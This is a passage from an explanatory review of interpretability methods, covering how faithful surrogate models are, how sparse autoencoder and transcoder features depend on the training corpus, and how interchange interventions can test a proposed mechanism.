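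The gap shrinks or reverses when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer, so it is not good evidence that the models give the same answers for different reasons. The table shows median figures for BoolQ with sentence deletions.

| Questions compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
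| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Suppose two models' log-odds both average 3 on the half of the questions where the answer is yes and −3 on the other half, and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. The two models' log-odds are unrelated within each half, but $r^2$ over all the questions is 0.48 because both models usually know the answer. This doesn't raise attribution fidelity, because subtracting one log-odds from another removes the overall level. The gap between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of different reasoning than it appears. The low attribution fidelity matters more to someone who hopes to explain a closed model with an open one.

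Deleting words also produces unusual texts. Neither model was probably trained on many passages with a verb missing. Models that behave alike on ordinary inputs can behave differently on strange ones, as Hooker and Mentch's networks did, so some of the disagreement may come from how the models handle broken sentences. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest also trying changes that preserve the meaning. They also point out that their tests don't cover open-ended writing, which is most of what people use language models for.

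An open model can still be a useful guide for some prompts. One comparison used Qwen 2.5-14B in place of GPT-4o to find the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the other prompts, it was right only 47% of the time.

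### Features fitted to a corpus

Many researchers with access to a language model's weights now fit surrogates to its activations. Write $h(x)$ for the activations at one layer when the model reads a text $x$. A sparse autoencoder converts them into a much longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

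Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Training chooses the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\lVert h(x)-\hat h(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)\big],$$

where $S$ is a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one text. People can then try to name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

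A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but takes the input of one component and predicts its output. It is therefore an ordinary surrogate, but for one component instead of the whole network. A sparse autoencoder only rebuilds the activations it receives, so it describes the network's internal state at one point in readable terms but doesn't imitate any step of the computation. In both cases $Q$ is the corpus of texts that the researchers run through the model.

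The corpus affects which features are worth including, because their number is limited. Suppose there is room for one more. On general text, a grammatical feature is active on 1% of tokens and lowers the squared error on those tokens by 1, which lowers the average error by 0.01. A feature for a rare disease lowers the error by 10, but it is active on only one token in 100,000, so it lowers the average by 0.0001. The grammatical feature is therefore the better choice. In a medical corpus where the disease feature is active on one token in 500, it lowers the average by 0.02 and is the better choice.

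O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found this effect in Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained sparse autoencoders on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose autoencoders of the same size, and had features for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. An auditor who searched those features for one of the other boroughs might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned about it.

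The size of the sample matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. The autoencoders trained on less data often rebuilt the activations nearly as well. But in one set of autoencoders for a Gemma 2 model, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the reference version, rising to 29% with 50 million. Similarly, extra queries made decision trees more stable without making them more faithful.

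More text may not remove the mismatch entirely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

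*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) partly defends the method. As Ghosh and colleagues summarise it, the features that change between runs contribute little to rebuilding the activations, and together they span directions that do recur. If so, much of the instability is like the difference between two decision trees that apply the same tests in a different order, though it still matters to anyone who names a single feature.

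### Choosing the texts

A language model, unlike a classifier, can write its own inputs, which helps with the choice of $Q$. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the marker that begins a text, let it continue, and used the generated text to train autoencoders. This text approximates the training distribution when the developer has not published the data. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model, autoencoders trained from two random starts shared 29% of their features when they used the model's own text, but only 13% when they used FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike the model's training data.

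However, features found using text the model generated were no more consistent than those found using ordinary web pages. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what the models learned. Logs of real requests, where they exist, are probably better than either.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, work out part of the cost of using the wrong corpus. On any corpus, the activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and the features learn to cover those. On other texts the main directions may be different. Let $\Pi_{\text{feat}}$ be the projection onto the directions that the features mainly cover, $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ the projection onto the main directions for the new texts, and $L$ the average squared length that a projection loses on the new texts. Then

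$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{feat}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2, \qquad \Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{feat}}\rVert_F.$$

The number $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two sets of directions are. The values $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the average squared activation along the strongest and weakest directions for the new texts, and $\gamma$ is the drop in this average from the weakest direction $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ keeps to the strongest one it leaves out. If all the new activations lie along one line and the features cover a single line at an angle $\theta$ to it, $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2\theta$ and the features miss a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the squared activation, which is 25% at 30 degrees.

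Lim and colleagues also propose a repair that adjusts $W_{\text{dec}}$ using about 2,000 sets of activations from the new texts. On prompts designed to elicit false statements, replacing the output of a GPT-2 component with the transcoder's version changed GPT-2's next-token prediction error by 0.047 before the repair and 0.001 after it. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a sparse autoencoder with 128,000 features, the repair only reduced the change from 0.065 to 0.060. The repair leaves the same features active but alters what each one adds to the activations, so a feature's earlier name may no longer fit. The repair also requires examples of the new texts, which may not be available before people start using the model.

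Poor reconstruction can at least serve as a warning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that texts unlike the training data activate more features and often have larger reconstruction errors. A researcher can measure the reconstruction error for each text, much as someone with a tree surrogate can run the network on the same input and compare the outputs.

### Does the surrogate work the same way?

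Two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so a surrogate may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack ones that the original has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers search a surrogate for a mechanism that produces deception and find none, they cannot conclude from this that the original is safe.

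Good surrogates for single components can also combine into a poor surrogate for the whole model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces one component's output from how well the whole model works with transcoders in place. Each transcoder is trained on activations from the original model. When transcoders replace earlier components too, their errors change the inputs to later ones, so the combined surrogate creates its own mismatch between $P$ and $Q$.

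Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* of an "illusion of understanding" when researchers test an explanation only on the distribution that produced it. They cite 2021 work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which single units appeared to represent simple concepts, partly because each data set covered a narrow range of texts. Readable features are not strong evidence either, since sparse autoencoders also find plausible ones in a network that has random weights and has learned nothing.

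Biderman and colleagues propose choosing new texts on which the supposed mechanism should still work but simpler shortcuts should fail. One explanation of the bracket network might be that it finds the matching bracket by depth. If most matching brackets in the sample happen to be 12 positions apart, a rule based on distance would fit nearly as well. Texts with other distances would distinguish the two explanations. This test deliberately uses a mismatch between distributions, whereas the mismatch that affected the credit card tree was unintended.

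Researchers with access to a model's internals can test an explanation by intervening on them as well as by comparing outputs, so the analogy with ordinary surrogates is weaker here. They can remove a feature's contribution during a run and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They can also copy an internal value from one run into another, which is called an interchange intervention. Suppose an explanation claims that certain activations in the bracket network record the type of the latest open bracket. After "([" the network predicts "]", and after "({" it predicts "}". If researchers copy those activations from the second run into the first, the network should now predict "}". If it still predicts "]", the claim is wrong or incomplete. Such a test can distinguish between explanations that match the network's outputs equally well.

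Looking at internal values without changing them is a much weaker test. In the study by Chlenski and colleagues, average attention to each sentence was very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904 on BoolQ. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in how deletions changed another model's answers, with a median $r^2$ of 0.002.

Researchers must still choose which texts to use when they intervene on a network. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism checked on selected examples may compute something different on other inputs of the same kind. An intervention can also combine internal values that no real text would produce together, and the network's response may then be as arbitrary as a hospital model's response to a patient record with conflicting diabetes fields.
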